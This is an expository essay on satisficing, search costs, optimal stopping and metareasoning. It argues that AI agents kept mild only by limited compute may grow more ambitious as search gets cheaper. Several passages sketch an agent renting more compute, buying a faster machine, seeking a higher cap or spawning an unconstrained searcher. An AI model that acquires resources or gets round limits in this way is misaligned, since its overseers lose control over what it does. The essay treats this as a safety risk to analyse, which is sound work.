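# Limited search and compute as a source of bounded ambition in AI agents

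## What it means for an agent to aim low because it cannot search far

Economists and computer scientists use "agent" to mean anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm or a piece of software. Most agents settle for less than the best outcome their goal allows, often because options take time to find and effort to compare, so they can consider only some of them. Researchers have studied this as bounded rationality since the 1950s, mostly to explain how people and companies behave. It also matters for AI agents, because a system that pursues its goal mildly while it can consider only a few plans may pursue it less mildly once it can consider many.

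Suppose a manufacturer tells a purchasing program to find a cheap supplier of steel brackets. The program collects ten offers and takes the cheapest. This isn't an extreme choice, since the best of ten offers drawn at random beats about 91 percent of the market on average. If offers became much easier to collect, the program could look at ten thousand. Whether it would do so depends on why it stopped at ten. If it did, and again took the cheapest, it would beat 99.99 percent of the market on average. Some offers that low may come from suppliers that skip safety tests or never mean to deliver, problems the instruction didn't mention.

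Search means generating and comparing possible actions or plans before acting. A search budget is the amount of time or computation an agent can use for search, or the number of options it can consider. A maximizer picks the available option with the highest expected value. A satisficer accepts an option once it is good enough by some standard. The term "satisficing" comes from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon.

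### Simon's account of the limited chooser

Economic theory in Simon's day assumed a chooser who knows every option, can work out where each one leads and can rank all the results. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon saw no evidence that people perform such computations in complex situations. He used chess to make a rough comparison between a full search and what a player needs to examine. Sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each player, allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal sequences. When Simon worked through two such positions looking only for lines that led to a clearly won game, he had to examine fewer than 100. The search was this small because the player only had to decide whether a move was good, not whether it was the best.

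The same paper describes a homeowner who considers any offer of $15,000 or more satisfactory and any lower offer unsatisfactory. The seller would do better with $25,000 than with $16,000, but Simon pointed out that both offers may never be available at once. Buyers may come one after another, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next. The seller can then decide on each offer using only the rule "take the first satisfactory offer".

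This still doesn't explain how the seller arrives at $15,000. In an appendix, Simon worked out the ideal answer, which is that on any given day the seller should accept any price above what he can expect to get by refusing and carrying on as well as possible. But calculating that figure requires practically complete knowledge of the chances of every future offer, which real sellers don't have. Simon's more "bumbling" seller starts with a high price, watches the offers that come in, and adjusts the price until an offer meets it. Psychologists call such a moving standard an aspiration level. It rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find.

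In Simon's account, a chooser who finds nothing satisfactory can also keep the same standard and consider more options. He called an organism more persistent the more it relies on widening its search in this way. In a companion paper of 1956, Simon applied the argument to animals. The biologist Nigel Franks describes the paper's central model as a hypothetical organism foraging for the food it needs to survive. Simon concluded that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but do not, in general, optimize.

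The original satisficer's standards can rise. Simon suggested measuring how easy a search is by the cost of getting better information, which implies that a chooser whose searches become easier will come to expect more from them. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) granted that, in the long run, choice with adapting aspiration levels might even be equivalent to optimal choice that accounts for search costs. He objected to the economist George Stigler's 1961 model, in which the buyer of a used car searches until one more inquiry costs as much as it brings in. Simon thought this required yet more calculation from a person who already had too much to calculate. The two men disagreed about how a chooser arrives at a standard, but on either account the standard can rise when search gets easier, so a satisficing machine may not stay mild.

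### Three reasons to stop at ten offers

In the brackets example, if the first nine offers are $5 or more apiece and the tenth is $4.80, the program accepts the tenth. At least three designs would lead to that purchase.

The program may have a fixed "good enough" target, set by its goal or its decision rule, that does not depend on how much effort searching takes. The manufacturer asked for brackets under $5, and the tenth offer was the first to qualify. People sometimes shop this way. In *Rationality within Reason*, the philosopher David Schmidtz (1992) describes how Jay Rosenberg listed the features he wanted in a house and decided to take the first house that had at least 85 percent of them. The first one he saw had 85 percent, and he bought it and stayed there.

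The program may instead have a cost-set threshold, which it adopts only because further search would cost more than it is expected to gain. Suppose checking an offer takes $40 of somebody's time, which makes another offer worth checking only while the best one so far is $5 or more. The program then also buys at $4.80, but it calculates its $5 threshold partly from the $40 cost of checking an offer.

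In the remaining design, the program works under a hard cap, which is an external limit on search. The manufacturer's account allows ten inquiries per order, so the program makes all ten and takes the cheapest option. It is a maximizer because it takes the best option it finds within the cap, rather than stopping at one that is "good enough".

Schmidtz's house-hunters search for one month and take the best house they have seen by the end of it. They set that limit themselves because looking at houses takes time from everything else they care about. If viewing a house took five minutes, they would have reason to set a different limit. A limit that an agent chooses on such grounds is closer to a threshold set by what searching takes from its other goals than to a hard cap, which here means one that somebody else holds in place.

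An observer who sees only this one purchase cannot tell which of the three designs made it. A longer record would reveal the capped program, which makes ten inquiries every time, even when the third offer is excellent, but it would not distinguish the other two. A program with a fixed target of $5 and a program whose costs happen to put its threshold at $5 will buy the same brackets from the same suppliers as long as conditions stay the same. Schmidtz notes that satisficers and optimizers who count the cost of looking may stop at the same point, but for different reasons, and that they need different information. The fixed-target program only has to look at the current offer, while the other must also estimate how likely a better offer is, how much better it would be and what finding it would cost.

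The programs respond differently when conditions change. If the cost of checking an offer falls from $40 to one cent, the fixed-target program still buys at the first price under $5. The program whose threshold depends on that cost lowers the threshold toward the cheapest price in the market and keeps looking. The capped program still stops after ten offers, but if its cap rises to ten thousand, it will check all ten thousand.

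A fixed target keeps an agent's ambition steady, but the target can be high or low. Schmidtz separates satisficing, a way of pursuing an end, from moderation, which concerns how much one wants. Someone who counts becoming a millionaire by thirty as "good enough" is a satisficer with immoderate wants, while a maximizer with few wants may need very little.

### Stopping when more search would be free

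Philosophers have argued for decades over whether it can make sense to stop at "good enough" when looking further has no downside. *Is Genuine Satisficing Rational?* (Henden, 2006) draws a distinction central to this debate, between ordinary and "genuine" satisficing. An ordinary satisficer who wants dinner considers a few restaurants and picks the first that will do, because finding the best one would probably take more trouble than it is worth. A genuine satisficer takes the lesser option while knowing that a better one is available and that settling for less saves no time or effort. In the standard example, from the philosopher Michael Slote, someone who has had a good lunch judges that the snack on the desk would be a small further pleasure, but leaves it because they are already content. Slote's book *Beyond Optimizing* (1989) also describes a house seller who accepts a satisfactory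 offer at once, even though waiting a few days for a higher one would carry no cost or risk.

Schmidtz rejects this. Suppose a seller receives offers of $200,000 and $210,000 at the same moment and prefers the larger. Both are satisfactory, so being satisfactory is no reason to choose the smaller one over the larger. Schmidtz holds that a choice is rational only if the chooser did not recognize clearly better reasons for one of the alternatives. He still gives satisficing a large place in a sensible life. People have many goals, and a person who wants life as a whole to go well will not spend it looking for the best toothpaste or the ideal moment to stop looking. But he considers the value of satisficing purely instrumental, because it comes from what the saved effort can achieve elsewhere.

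The manuscript *We Are Optimizers* argues that every defensible case of satisficing turns out to be optimizing once all the costs and values are counted. It uses an example from Patricia Greenspan, who stayed on the Italian Riviera during a holiday although she could have gone on to Rome and would have been happier there. Suppose she has seven days left, and each day is worth 10 units of enjoyment on the Riviera and 12 in Rome, but going to Rome takes a day of travel and 2 units of hassle. Rome then yields 6 × 12 − 2 = 70 units, and the Riviera yields 7 × 10 = 70. On these figures, she has not settled for less by staying.

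Her contentment in that example is justified only because the journey takes time. If it took none, Rome would be worth 82 against the Riviera's 70, and the traveller in the reconstruction should go there, as expected with a cost-set threshold. The weakness of the argument is that the figures were picked to balance, and with enough freedom to pick figures, almost any choice can come out as optimal. Schmidtz had already warned against crediting people with calculations that they often do not perform. *We Are Optimizers* concedes that whether somebody satisfices or optimizes depends on how one interprets a thought process that nobody else can see, which is a problem for both camps.

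Henden takes a position in between. He argues that it is always irrational to knowingly pass over an option one has identified as better, but that it may be permissible to settle for a satisfactory option when one knows only that the set contains something better and cannot tell which option it is. His example is a traveller who picks familiar, slightly dull Paris, believing that Dubai, Barcelona or Johannesburg would be better but not knowing which. The purchasing program with ten offers in hand is in a similar position, since it can calculate that a cheaper supplier almost certainly exists among the ten thousand but cannot identify one. Once it runs the larger search and can identify one, Henden's defence no longer applies to settling for one of the ten.

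How much of this carries over to machines depends on whether the fixed target is part of the goal or a rule added to it. If the manufacturer gains nothing from a price below $5, the target is part of the goal. An offer of $4.80 is then as good as an offer of $3, and a maximizer could also stop there, so the critics of genuine satisficing have no objection. If the manufacturer does prefer $3 and the target is only a rule added to that preference, the program is a genuine satisficer of the kind that Schmidtz and Henden call irrational. A programmer can still build it, and it will run, but its goal gives it no reason to keep following the rule.

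Simon wrote in 1955 that every model of choice divides the world into what the chooser controls and what the chooser must take as given, and he counted limits on computing capacity among the givens. He separated the question of how an organism should act within its limits from the question of how its capabilities could be increased, and he set the second aside. A search upgrade is anything an agent can buy, build or change that makes its later searches larger, faster, cheaper or better directed. Such an upgrade moves computing capacity into the part of the world that the agent controls. The purchasing program might rent more computing power, write itself a quicker way of comparing offers, ask its owner for a higher cap, or build a second program that searches without any target. Which of the three limits, the fixed target, the cost-set threshold or the hard cap, would still hold its ambition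 down once it could do these things?

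## How search costs set the point at which an agent stops looking

The purchasing program with a cost-set threshold took the $4.80 offer because the expected saving from another check was less than the cost of checking. Economists have worked out where such a threshold should sit. Their result also shows how much an agent gains from a search upgrade that makes each option cheaper to examine.

Stigler (1961) observed in *The Economics of Information* that sellers ask different prices for the same thing. In February 1959, for example, 27 Chicago dealers quoted prices from $2,350 to $2,515 for an identical Chevrolet. A buyer who visits more dealers can expect a lower best price, but each visit lowers it by less than the one before. In Stigler's simplest example, half the sellers ask $2 and half ask $3. The buyer expects to pay $2.50 after one quotation, $2.25 after two and about $2.13 after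 three, so the second quotation saves 25 cents and the third half as much.

In Stigler's model, a buyer works out in advance how many sellers to visit before another visit would cost more than it is expected to save. This is a little wasteful, since a buyer who gets a superb price from the first seller would do better to take it and stop searching. Later economists let the searcher decide after each offer whether to continue.

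### Where the threshold comes from

*Economics of Information and Job Search* (McCall, 1970) considers a job seeker who incurs a cost, c, for every offer. This cost includes fares, lost opportunities and the unpleasantness of looking for work. The seeker knows the distribution of wages but not the next offer, and must accept or refuse each offer as it comes.

Suppose the seeker has just refused an offer. The money already spent is gone, and the next offer will come from the same distribution as the last, so the seeker is back in the starting position. Let r be the value of that position, minus all future search costs. Like Simon's ideal house seller, the seeker should accept any offer worth at least r and refuse anything lower, so r is also the threshold.

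To find r, consider what happens when the search starts. The seeker pays c, sees an offer worth X, and then has either X or r, whichever is larger. Writing E for the average over all possible offers,

r = E[max(X, r)] − c.

Subtracting r from both sides and rearranging gives

c = E[max(X − r, 0)].

The right-hand side is the expected amount by which one more draw exceeds r, counting a draw below r as zero. With a lower threshold, the seeker would accept some offers when another draw was worth more than its cost, and with a higher one it would keep drawing when the expected gain was less than the cost.

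The equation is easy to solve when payoffs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A draw beats r with probability 1 − r, and when it does, it beats r by (1 − r)/2 on average. The expected excess is therefore (1 − r)²/2, and setting this equal to c gives r = 1 − √(2c). The mathematician Thomas Ferguson derives the same result in *Applications. Markov Models*.

When each draw costs 0.02, the threshold is 0.8. One draw in five meets it on average, so the agent expects to make 5 draws. The option it accepts is worth 0.9 on average, or 0.8 after subtracting the expected search cost of 0.1. If the cost per draw falls to 0.005, the threshold rises to 0.9 and the agent expects to make 10 draws. It now rejects an option worth 0.85, which it would have accepted before, even though its goal and the available options haven't changed. Simon's aspiration levels also rise when good options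 are easy to find, but in this model one can calculate by how much.

Ferguson also shows that the rule is the same whether or not the agent can go back to options it passed over. The threshold stays the same throughout the search, so an option that was too poor when it appeared is still too poor later. This result depends on the agent having no deadline and knowing the distribution from the start.

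McCall's job seeker can also decide not to look at all. Searching isn't worthwhile if staying out of work is worth more than r, and McCall used this to explain why some discouraged workers drop out of the labour market. A lower search cost can bring them back. In the uniform example, an agent that already has something worth 0.85 would not search at a cost of 0.02 per draw, but would at 0.005.

### What an agent should pay for cheaper search

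Since r is the net value of a search, an agent can find what an upgrade is worth by subtracting the old threshold from the new one. McCall values lower search costs for job seekers in the same way. Cutting the cost per draw from 0.02 to 0.005 raises r from 0.8 to 0.9, so the upgrade is worth 0.1 per task. If it costs 5, it breaks even after 50 tasks, so an agent should buy it only if it has more than 50 tasks ahead.

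This changes if the agent cares less about later tasks or thinks they may never arrive. Suppose each task counts 0.98 times as much as the one before. The gains from an endless series of tasks then add up to 0.1/(1 − 0.98) = 5, and the upgrade only breaks even. If the factor is 0.95, the gains add up to just 2, less than the 5 needed for the upgrade, so the agent should not upgrade. It will keep accepting options worth 0.8 indefinitely, although it would prefer better ones.

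*"Worthwhile-to-move" behaviors as temporary satisficing without too many sacrificing processes* (Attouch and Soubeyran, 2009) gives a more general version of this calculation, in a model of people and organizations that improve step by step. A change is worthwhile if the improvement per period, multiplied by the time the agent will enjoy it, covers a sufficient share of the cost of changing. When that cost is high enough, an agent that makes only worthwhile changes eventually settles into a permanent routine, which may be worse than any local optimum. When the cost is zero, every improvement is worth making. An agent that stays mild because of the cost of upgrading therefore has no reason to stay mild if that cost falls.

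The size of the job also affects when an agent stops looking. Stigler pointed out that a buyer saves more by searching when the purchase is large, or when the same sellers stay cheap and one search can serve many later purchases. In the uniform example, quadrupling the value of every option has the same effect on behaviour as cutting the cost of a draw to a quarter. The agent goes from accepting the top fifth of options to accepting only the top tenth. A firm could therefore make its purchasing program more selective by giving it bigger orders, without changing its software.

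An upgrade can also direct a search better without changing the cost per draw. Suppose a new tool discards the worse half of all options before the agent pays to examine them. The agent would have rejected those options anyway, so the tool doubles the chance that each draw is acceptable. At a cost of 0.02 per draw, the threshold rises to about 0.86, as it would if the cost had fallen to 0.01.

An agent with a fixed target may want the same upgrades, even though they don't raise its standard. If it must find an option worth at least 0.8, it still makes 5 draws on average after the cost per draw falls to 0.005, but its total search cost falls from 0.1 to 0.025. This saves 0.075 per task, which covers the cost of the upgrade after 67 tasks.

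### When good options have no ceiling

In the uniform example no option is worth more than 1, so even free search could raise the threshold only to 1. No upgrade can therefore add more than √(2c) per task, which is 0.2 when a draw costs 0.02. Cutting the cost of a draw to a quarter adds 0.1, half of that maximum. A second such cut adds 0.05, and a third adds 0.025. If each cut costs 5, recovering that cost takes 50, 100 and 200 tasks respectively, so the agent will eventually run out of upgrades worth buying.

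Some distributions don't have such a limit. Suppose the chance of a payoff above x is 1/x² for any x of at least 1. Three-quarters of the options are worth less than 2, but one in 10,000 is worth more than 100. The expected excess over r is 1/r, so the stopping rule gives r = 1/c. Cutting c from 0.02 to 0.005, which raised the uniform threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, raises this one from 50 to 200.

Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed because extremely good options, though rare, are common enough to dominate the calculation. An exponential distribution falls between the two. Its payoffs have no upper limit, but very large ones become rare much faster than in a heavy-tailed distribution. When the average payoff is 1, the threshold is the natural logarithm of 1/c. The table shows what happens in each case when the cost of a draw falls from 0.02 to 0.005.

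| Payoffs | Threshold | Expected draws | Total spent on search per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 5 to 10 | 0.10 to 0.05 |
| Exponential with an average of 1 | 3.9 to 5.3 | 50 to 200 | 1 to 1 |
| Chance of more than x is 1/x² | 50 to 200 | 2,500 to 40,000 | 50 to 200 |

The three rows use different payoff scales, so the directions of change are more useful to compare than the thresholds themselves. When each draw costs a quarter as much, an agent facing uniform payoffs makes twice as many draws and spends half as much in total. With the heavy tail, it makes sixteen times as many draws, so its total spending quadruples. A second cut of the same proportion would raise the heavy-tail threshold from 200 to 800 and be worth 600 per task, compared with 150 for the first, so each cut makes the next more valuable. Under the exponential distribution, each such cut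 adds about 1.4, regardless of earlier cuts.

In the heavy-tailed case, the variance is infinite, and Ferguson notes that the usual guarantee of an optimal stopping rule then fails. Herbert Robbins proved that the threshold rule is still the best among rules whose expected losses are finite. But other rules have infinite expected gains and infinite expected losses, and it isn't clear how to compare those with anything. A more practical objection is that the rewards of real tasks are limited. Even the cheapest supplier charges something for a bracket, for example. A real distribution can therefore look heavy-tailed only up to some point, beyond which its ceiling matters as it does in the uniform case. But if that ceiling is far beyond anything the agent has the resources to look for today, it does little to slow the early upgrades.

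The importance of rare successes also affects where an agent looks first. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) describes a searcher called Pandora, who faces closed boxes that differ in cost, delay and possible contents. Each box has a "reservation price", the reward at which she would stop searching if she had an unlimited supply of boxes just like it. She should open the box with the highest reservation price first and stop once the best reward so far exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed.

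In Weitzman's example, a firm can develop one or both of two production technologies but will use only one of them. The alpha process costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. The omega process costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20 percent chance of saving 240 and an 80 percent chance of saving nothing. With interest at 10 percent per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. The firm should start with omega, although most people would start with alpha, because omega's reservation price is about 58 and alpha's is about 56. The whole program has an expected value of 56.3 if the firm starts with omega and 55.9 if it starts with alpha.

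The difference is small, but the reason for it is general. If omega fails, the firm can still develop alpha, so a poor result matters less than it would if the firm had to accept it. Changes to a box's outcomes below its reservation price have no effect on that price, while a wider spread among the good outcomes raises it. Weitzman's result therefore gives even an agent that counts the resources each step uses a reason to examine unlikely plans with very large payoffs before safe, ordinary ones, provided it can discard the plans that fail.

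### Aiming too high and aiming too low

The stopping rule requires the agent to know the distribution it is drawing from, and an agent that misjudges it will set the wrong threshold. McCall showed that a job seeker who overestimates the wages on offer searches for too long, and one who underestimates them stops too soon. Overestimating can be much worse, because the agent may never stop. For example, an agent that sets a threshold of 0.8 because it believes payoffs go up to 1 will never accept anything if they actually end at 0.79.

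Setting the threshold too high is worse than setting it too low, even when the agent eventually finds something. With uniform payoffs again and a cost of 0.02 per draw, the best threshold is 0.8. An agent that uses 0.65 instead ends up with about 0.77 after costs, a loss of about 0.03. An agent that uses 0.95 makes 20 draws on average and ends up with 0.575, a loss of more than 0.2.

Landgren, Langendorf and Burgess (2026), in *Optimal ambition in business, politics, and life*, found the same imbalance in a model where searching uses up time. The searcher has a fixed number of periods. In each period it tries a new strategy and receives whatever that strategy yields, until it finds one that meets its threshold, which it keeps for the remaining periods. Trying a new strategy carries no fee, but it leaves one fewer period for using a strategy already known to be good.

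Suppose the rewards follow a bell curve and are measured in standard deviations above the average strategy. Landgren and colleagues put the best threshold at about 1.6 for a search of 100 periods. Roughly one strategy in 18 is that good. The searcher spends about 18 periods trying strategies, which yield zero on average, and the other 82 using one that yields about 2.02. Its average over all 100 periods is about 1.66.

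They also prove that the best threshold is finite for any fixed number of periods and rises as the number of periods grows. A higher threshold improves the strategy the searcher eventually keeps but leaves less time to use it. If the threshold is high enough, the searcher almost never settles, and its average reward falls to that of a strategy picked at random. When there are more periods, a long search takes up a smaller share of them. With 1,000 periods, the same formula gives a best threshold of about 2.4, which only about one strategy in 120 reaches.

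For a machine, working faster has the same effect as having more time. If an agent with 100 periods becomes able to try ten strategies in the time it used to need for one, it effectively has 1,000 periods. Its best threshold rises by only half, because very good results are rare on a bell curve. The threshold could rise much further on a heavier-tailed distribution.

Landgren and colleagues found that aiming too high hurts a searcher more than aiming too low. With 100 periods, a searcher averages 1.17 if it sets its threshold one standard deviation too low, at 0.6, but only 0.58 if it sets it one standard deviation too high, at 2.6, where it spends about 80 of the periods trying strategies. An agent that isn't sure how good the available strategies are therefore has good reason to err on the side of aiming low.

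But this reason for modesty weakens as the agent's capacity to search grows. In a search of 1,000 periods, the same threshold of 2.6 yields an average of about 2.3, close to the best possible 2.4. In the uniform example, a threshold of 0.95 loses more than 0.2 relative to the best threshold when each draw costs 0.02, but only 0.025 when each draw costs 0.005. An agent that learned to be modest because overreaching lowered its payoff could therefore stop being modest after an upgrade, and its own payoff would justify the change.

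### A cap on the number of options

If a hard cap limits an agent to examining N options, and payoffs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the best option averages N/(N + 1). This mirrors Stigler's result that the lowest of n prices on the same scale averages 1/(n + 1). The gain from raising the cap shrinks quickly as N grows. Going from 10 options to 20 adds 0.043, while going from 100 to 200 adds only 0.005.

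Two decades after his paper, Stigler gave car buyers the same advice in The Christian Science Monitor's *A Stigler forte*. He estimated that someone who had already been to five dealers would gain perhaps $5 or $10 by visiting 15 more. The Chevrolet prices in his paper had a standard deviation of $42, and if they followed a bell curve, the extra 15 visits would have saved closer to $30. That is still a poor return on 15 trips across Chicago, though it might be an excellent one for a program that can request a quotation in a second.

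With the heavy-tailed payoffs described above, the gain from each extra draw also shrinks, but the expected best payoff keeps growing without limit. The best of 10 draws averages about 5.7 and the best of 10,000 about 177, so a thousand times as many options gives an agent roughly 31 times the payoff. If draws are free, a capped agent always expects to gain at least a little from a higher cap, so its own calculation gives it no reason to prefer the old one.

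When each draw has a cost, fixing the number of draws in advance is usually inefficient. With uniform payoffs and a cost of 0.02 per draw, the best fixed number is 6, which leaves the agent with about 0.74 on average after costs. If the agent instead stops at the first option worth at least 0.8, it takes 5 draws and keeps 0.80 after costs, on average.

AI developers face this choice when they use "best-of-N sampling", in which a language model writes N answers to a prompt, a second model (the reward model) scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. N is normally the same for every prompt, even though the model answers some prompts well on the first attempt and needs many attempts for others. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) treats each answer as one of Weitzman's boxes, with the cost of generating the answer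 as the cost of opening the box.

The distribution of scores for a prompt isn't known in advance, so their system estimates the threshold as it goes. It fits a curve to the higher scores seen so far, uses the curve to calculate a deliberately high estimate of the threshold, and stops when the best answer exceeds that estimate. Early on, when there are few scores, the allowance for error is large and the system tends to keep sampling. The allowance shrinks as more answers come in.

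Kalayci and colleagues tested the method on 1,600 combinations of 200 prompts, four language models and two reward models. They compared it with the best fixed N for each combination, counting both the quality of the answer and the compute used to produce it. The method did better in nearly all cases without being given that N beforehand. They also tested a version that stops at a quality level set by the user. At the more demanding levels, it matched the quality of best-of-N sampling with 15 to 35 percent fewer answers, and the reduction was largest at the strictest levels.

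That second version has a fixed target, so cheaper computation would reduce its costs without changing its standard. The version that counts costs would become more demanding, but only up to a limit set by how Kalayci and colleagues defined the payoff. They gave full value to any answer that scores at least as well as the estimated 99th percentile for its prompt, and no extra value to anything better. As the cost of generating an answer approaches zero, the threshold rises toward that level, which about one in a hundred answers reaches, and goes no higher.

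## How an agent decides how much to think

An agent can know all its options and still not know which is best. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, quotes a puzzle from the statistician Leonard Savage about someone who must bet on a remote digit of π. The person could calculate the digit, so standard decision theory requires them to do so before betting, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without creating a paradox.

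Taking another step of thought is like seeking another job offer in McCall's model, since both take effort and may not lead to something better. But the thinking agent uses that effort to learn more about options it already has.

### The value of one more thought

In 1968 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that a chess program should choose which lines of play to examine by how much examining them is likely to improve its move. He later distinguished ordinary rationality from "type II" rationality, which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs" (quoted in Russell and Subramanian, *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, 1995).

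*Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) applies the same idea to programs that advise doctors. It divides the value of using such a program into what its answer adds to the decision and what the doctor loses by waiting for it. In an emergency, a rough rule that gives an answer now can be worth more than a complete analysis that gives a better answer later.

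The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a general theory of metareasoning, or reasoning about one's own reasoning, in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Its central quantity is the value of computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines this as how much a decision is expected to improve if the agent performs a computation and then continues in the best way, minus the cost of those computations. When no computation has a positive value, the agent stops thinking and acts.

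Suppose action A is worth 0.6 for certain. The agent estimates action B at 0.5, but B is really worth either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chance, and thinking would reveal which. Without thinking, the agent takes A and gets 0.6. If it thinks, half the time it discovers that B is worth 0.9 and takes it, and the other half it falls back on A. The expected result before costs is

½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.75.

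Thinking adds 0.15, so it is worth doing whenever it uses up less than that. On a processor where it uses up 0.2, the agent always takes A without thinking. On a faster processor, where it uses up 0.05, the agent thinks first and takes B half the time. If A is an ordinary plan and B a drastic one, the agent goes from never doing anything drastic to doing so in half of its decisions, although its goal and options are the same.

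The faster processor is worth 0.1 per decision, because the net result rises from 0.6 to 0.7. A processor that only reduced the penalty for thinking to 0.16 would be worth nothing, since the agent still wouldn't think. Someone who tested the agent after a few small improvements like that could wrongly conclude that speed doesn't affect it.

An agent that considers one step of thought at a time will often stop too soon. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) analyses a rule that values the next step as if no other could follow it. Suppose an agent needs two steps to find out what option B is worth, each step reduces its payoff by 0.05, and the first reveals nothing by itself. The rule counts only the first step's loss of 0.05, so the agent stops, although taking both steps would gain 0.15 for a loss of 0.1. The paper also proves that whenever an agent following this rule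 keeps thinking, the best possible policy would keep thinking too.

An agent can be shortsighted about upgrades in the same way. Suppose the penalty for thinking is 0.2 and each of two upgrades would lower it by 0.05. Neither upgrade is worth anything alone, but together they are worth 0.05 per decision. An agent that evaluates them one at a time will adopt neither, so it will seem milder than an agent with the same goal that looks further ahead.

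Hay and colleagues also found that an ideal agent takes, on average, no more thinking steps than the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for each step. Perfect information is worth 0.15 in the example, so the agent averages at most 3 steps when the penalty is 0.05 and at most 300 when it is 0.0005.

This limit applies only to the average. In another of their examples, the agent compares an action worth one half with one that succeeds either a third or two-thirds of the time. It can simulate the second action, but each simulation slightly reduces its final payoff. If the reduction is suitably small, the agent continues until successes outnumber failures by two, or the reverse. Successes and failures may keep cancelling out. Each time they do, the agent has its original estimate again and the same reason as before to run another simulation, since it can't recover what it lost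 on the earlier ones. Even an ideal agent can therefore lose more by deliberating than the decision is worth, so taking these losses into account does not guarantee that an agent stays within any particular compute budget.

### The best program for a given machine

Working out the value of a computation can take a lot of computation. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) describes the exact calculation as intractable in general, so researchers approximate it. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, pointed out that an agent can't use the same resources for both metareasoning and carrying out a solution, so it has to divide them between the two.

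Russell and Subramanian concluded that perfect metareasoning is seldom useful, because deciding what to compute is often harder than the original problem. They proposed judging the agent's whole program instead of each separate train of thought. Let M be a machine, L(M) the set of programs it can run, and E the environment, or range of environments, in which it will work. Write V(l, M, E) for the expected value of what happens when M runs program l in E. The agent is bounded-optimal if its program is

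l\* = the l in L(M) that makes V(l, M, E) largest.

Unlike perfect rationality, this is a standard that a real machine can meet. A program that always finds the best chess move might take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. But a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected results under tournament rules, so the definition makes sense even if nobody knows which program that is.

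The best program depends on the speed of the machine. Russell and Subramanian give an example with three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce decisions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is 5 seconds, the best program runs the second procedure. On a machine twice as fast, the third would finish in 3.5 seconds, so the best program would run that instead. A faster machine can do more computing before a fixed deadline, but not within a fixed number of computing steps.

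The definition holds the machine M fixed. A bounded-optimal agent already runs the best program for its machine, so rewriting its software could not improve its expected results on that machine. Most real agents could still improve. Russell and Subramanian found that, in a simulated mail-sorting facility, the best sequence of procedures performed about 7 percent better than the best single procedure on the same hardware.

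### When the machine is for sale

If machines have prices, the designer has to choose a machine and a program together. With p(M) as the price of machine M, the best pair is the one that makes

V(l, M, E) − p(M)

largest. In the example with actions A and B, the fast machine gains 0.1 per decision, so if it costs 3 more than the slow one, it pays for itself after 30 decisions.

A designer can make this calculation before the agent exists, but an agent that is already running may also be able to act on it. Russell and Subramanian's definition allows for this, since the environment E can include a way to buy a faster machine, or to rent one and send it problems. The best program for a slow machine M may then be a short one that starts by acquiring a faster machine. In that case M is only the agent's starting point, and a bounded-optimal agent stays small only if E offers no upgrade worth its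 price.

Russell and Subramanian suggested that an agent that learns, but whose program is too small to settle into one good design, might have to "rewrite itself as it becomes obsolete". They also speculated that good designs would remain stable over a fairly wide range of machine speeds. But an agent can behave very differently on a faster machine even if its design stays the same. In the A and B example, the agent follows the same rule of thinking whenever the benefits outweigh the drawbacks on both processors. The rule always leads to A on the slow processor, but leads to B half the time on the fast one.

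### Deciding how to decide

An agent choosing which machine to buy, or how long to think, must first decide how much effort to spend on that choice. In *Why Bounded Rationality?*, Conlisk (1996) calls the original problem P and the problem of how much effort to spend on it F(P). Solving F(P) also takes effort, which creates the problem F(F(P)), and so on without end. Conlisk asks why an agent that cannot solve P should be able to solve F(P), which is often more complicated.

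One model covers how an agent decides how much to think about a problem, but leaves out the effort of making that decision. The agent has a rule of thumb that takes no effort to use, and the more effort it makes beyond that, the closer its choice tends to get to the perfect one. If the downside of effort is extremely large, the agent just uses the rule. If effort has no downside, it makes the perfect choice. In between, it stops when the expected gain from a little more effort equals the added downside. The economists William Baumol and Richard Quandt called this an "optimally imperfect decision" in 1964.

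Conlisk's best defence of this model is that an agent might learn the right amount of effort through practice, without calculating it. He considers the conditions for this delicate. The agent must face a long series of problems that deserve about the same effort, and it must settle on that amount.

Psychologists have used this kind of learning to explain human thought. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) reviews resource-rational analysis, which treats human thinking as the best use of limited mental resources. In one model it describes, by Lieder and Griffiths, people learn from experience which way of thinking suits each kind of problem.

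Oh and Gobet also describe a method that De Sabbata and colleagues introduced in 2024 for training language models to judge how much reasoning to write before they answer. During training, each piece of reasoning earns a reward equal to

log(chance of the correct answer with the reasoning) − log(chance without it) − γ × (length in tokens).

A token is a word or part of a word, and γ is the penalty that the developers set for each one. If a piece of reasoning raises the chance of the correct answer from 20 to 80 percent, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. With a penalty of 0.01 per token, the gain exceeds the total penalty if the reasoning is shorter than 139 tokens. With a penalty of 0.001, the reasoning can be ten times as long. Models trained this way learn to reason briefly about easy problems and longer about hard ones.

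The trained model relies on a habit instead of solving F(P). That habit depends on the price of computation used in training, γ, which may differ from what computation costs later. If computation becomes ten times cheaper, a model with fixed weights will still reason about as briefly as before. It therefore behaves more like an agent with a fixed target than one whose threshold follows costs. But its developers pay for the computation, so the lower cost gives them a reason to train the next version with a lower γ.

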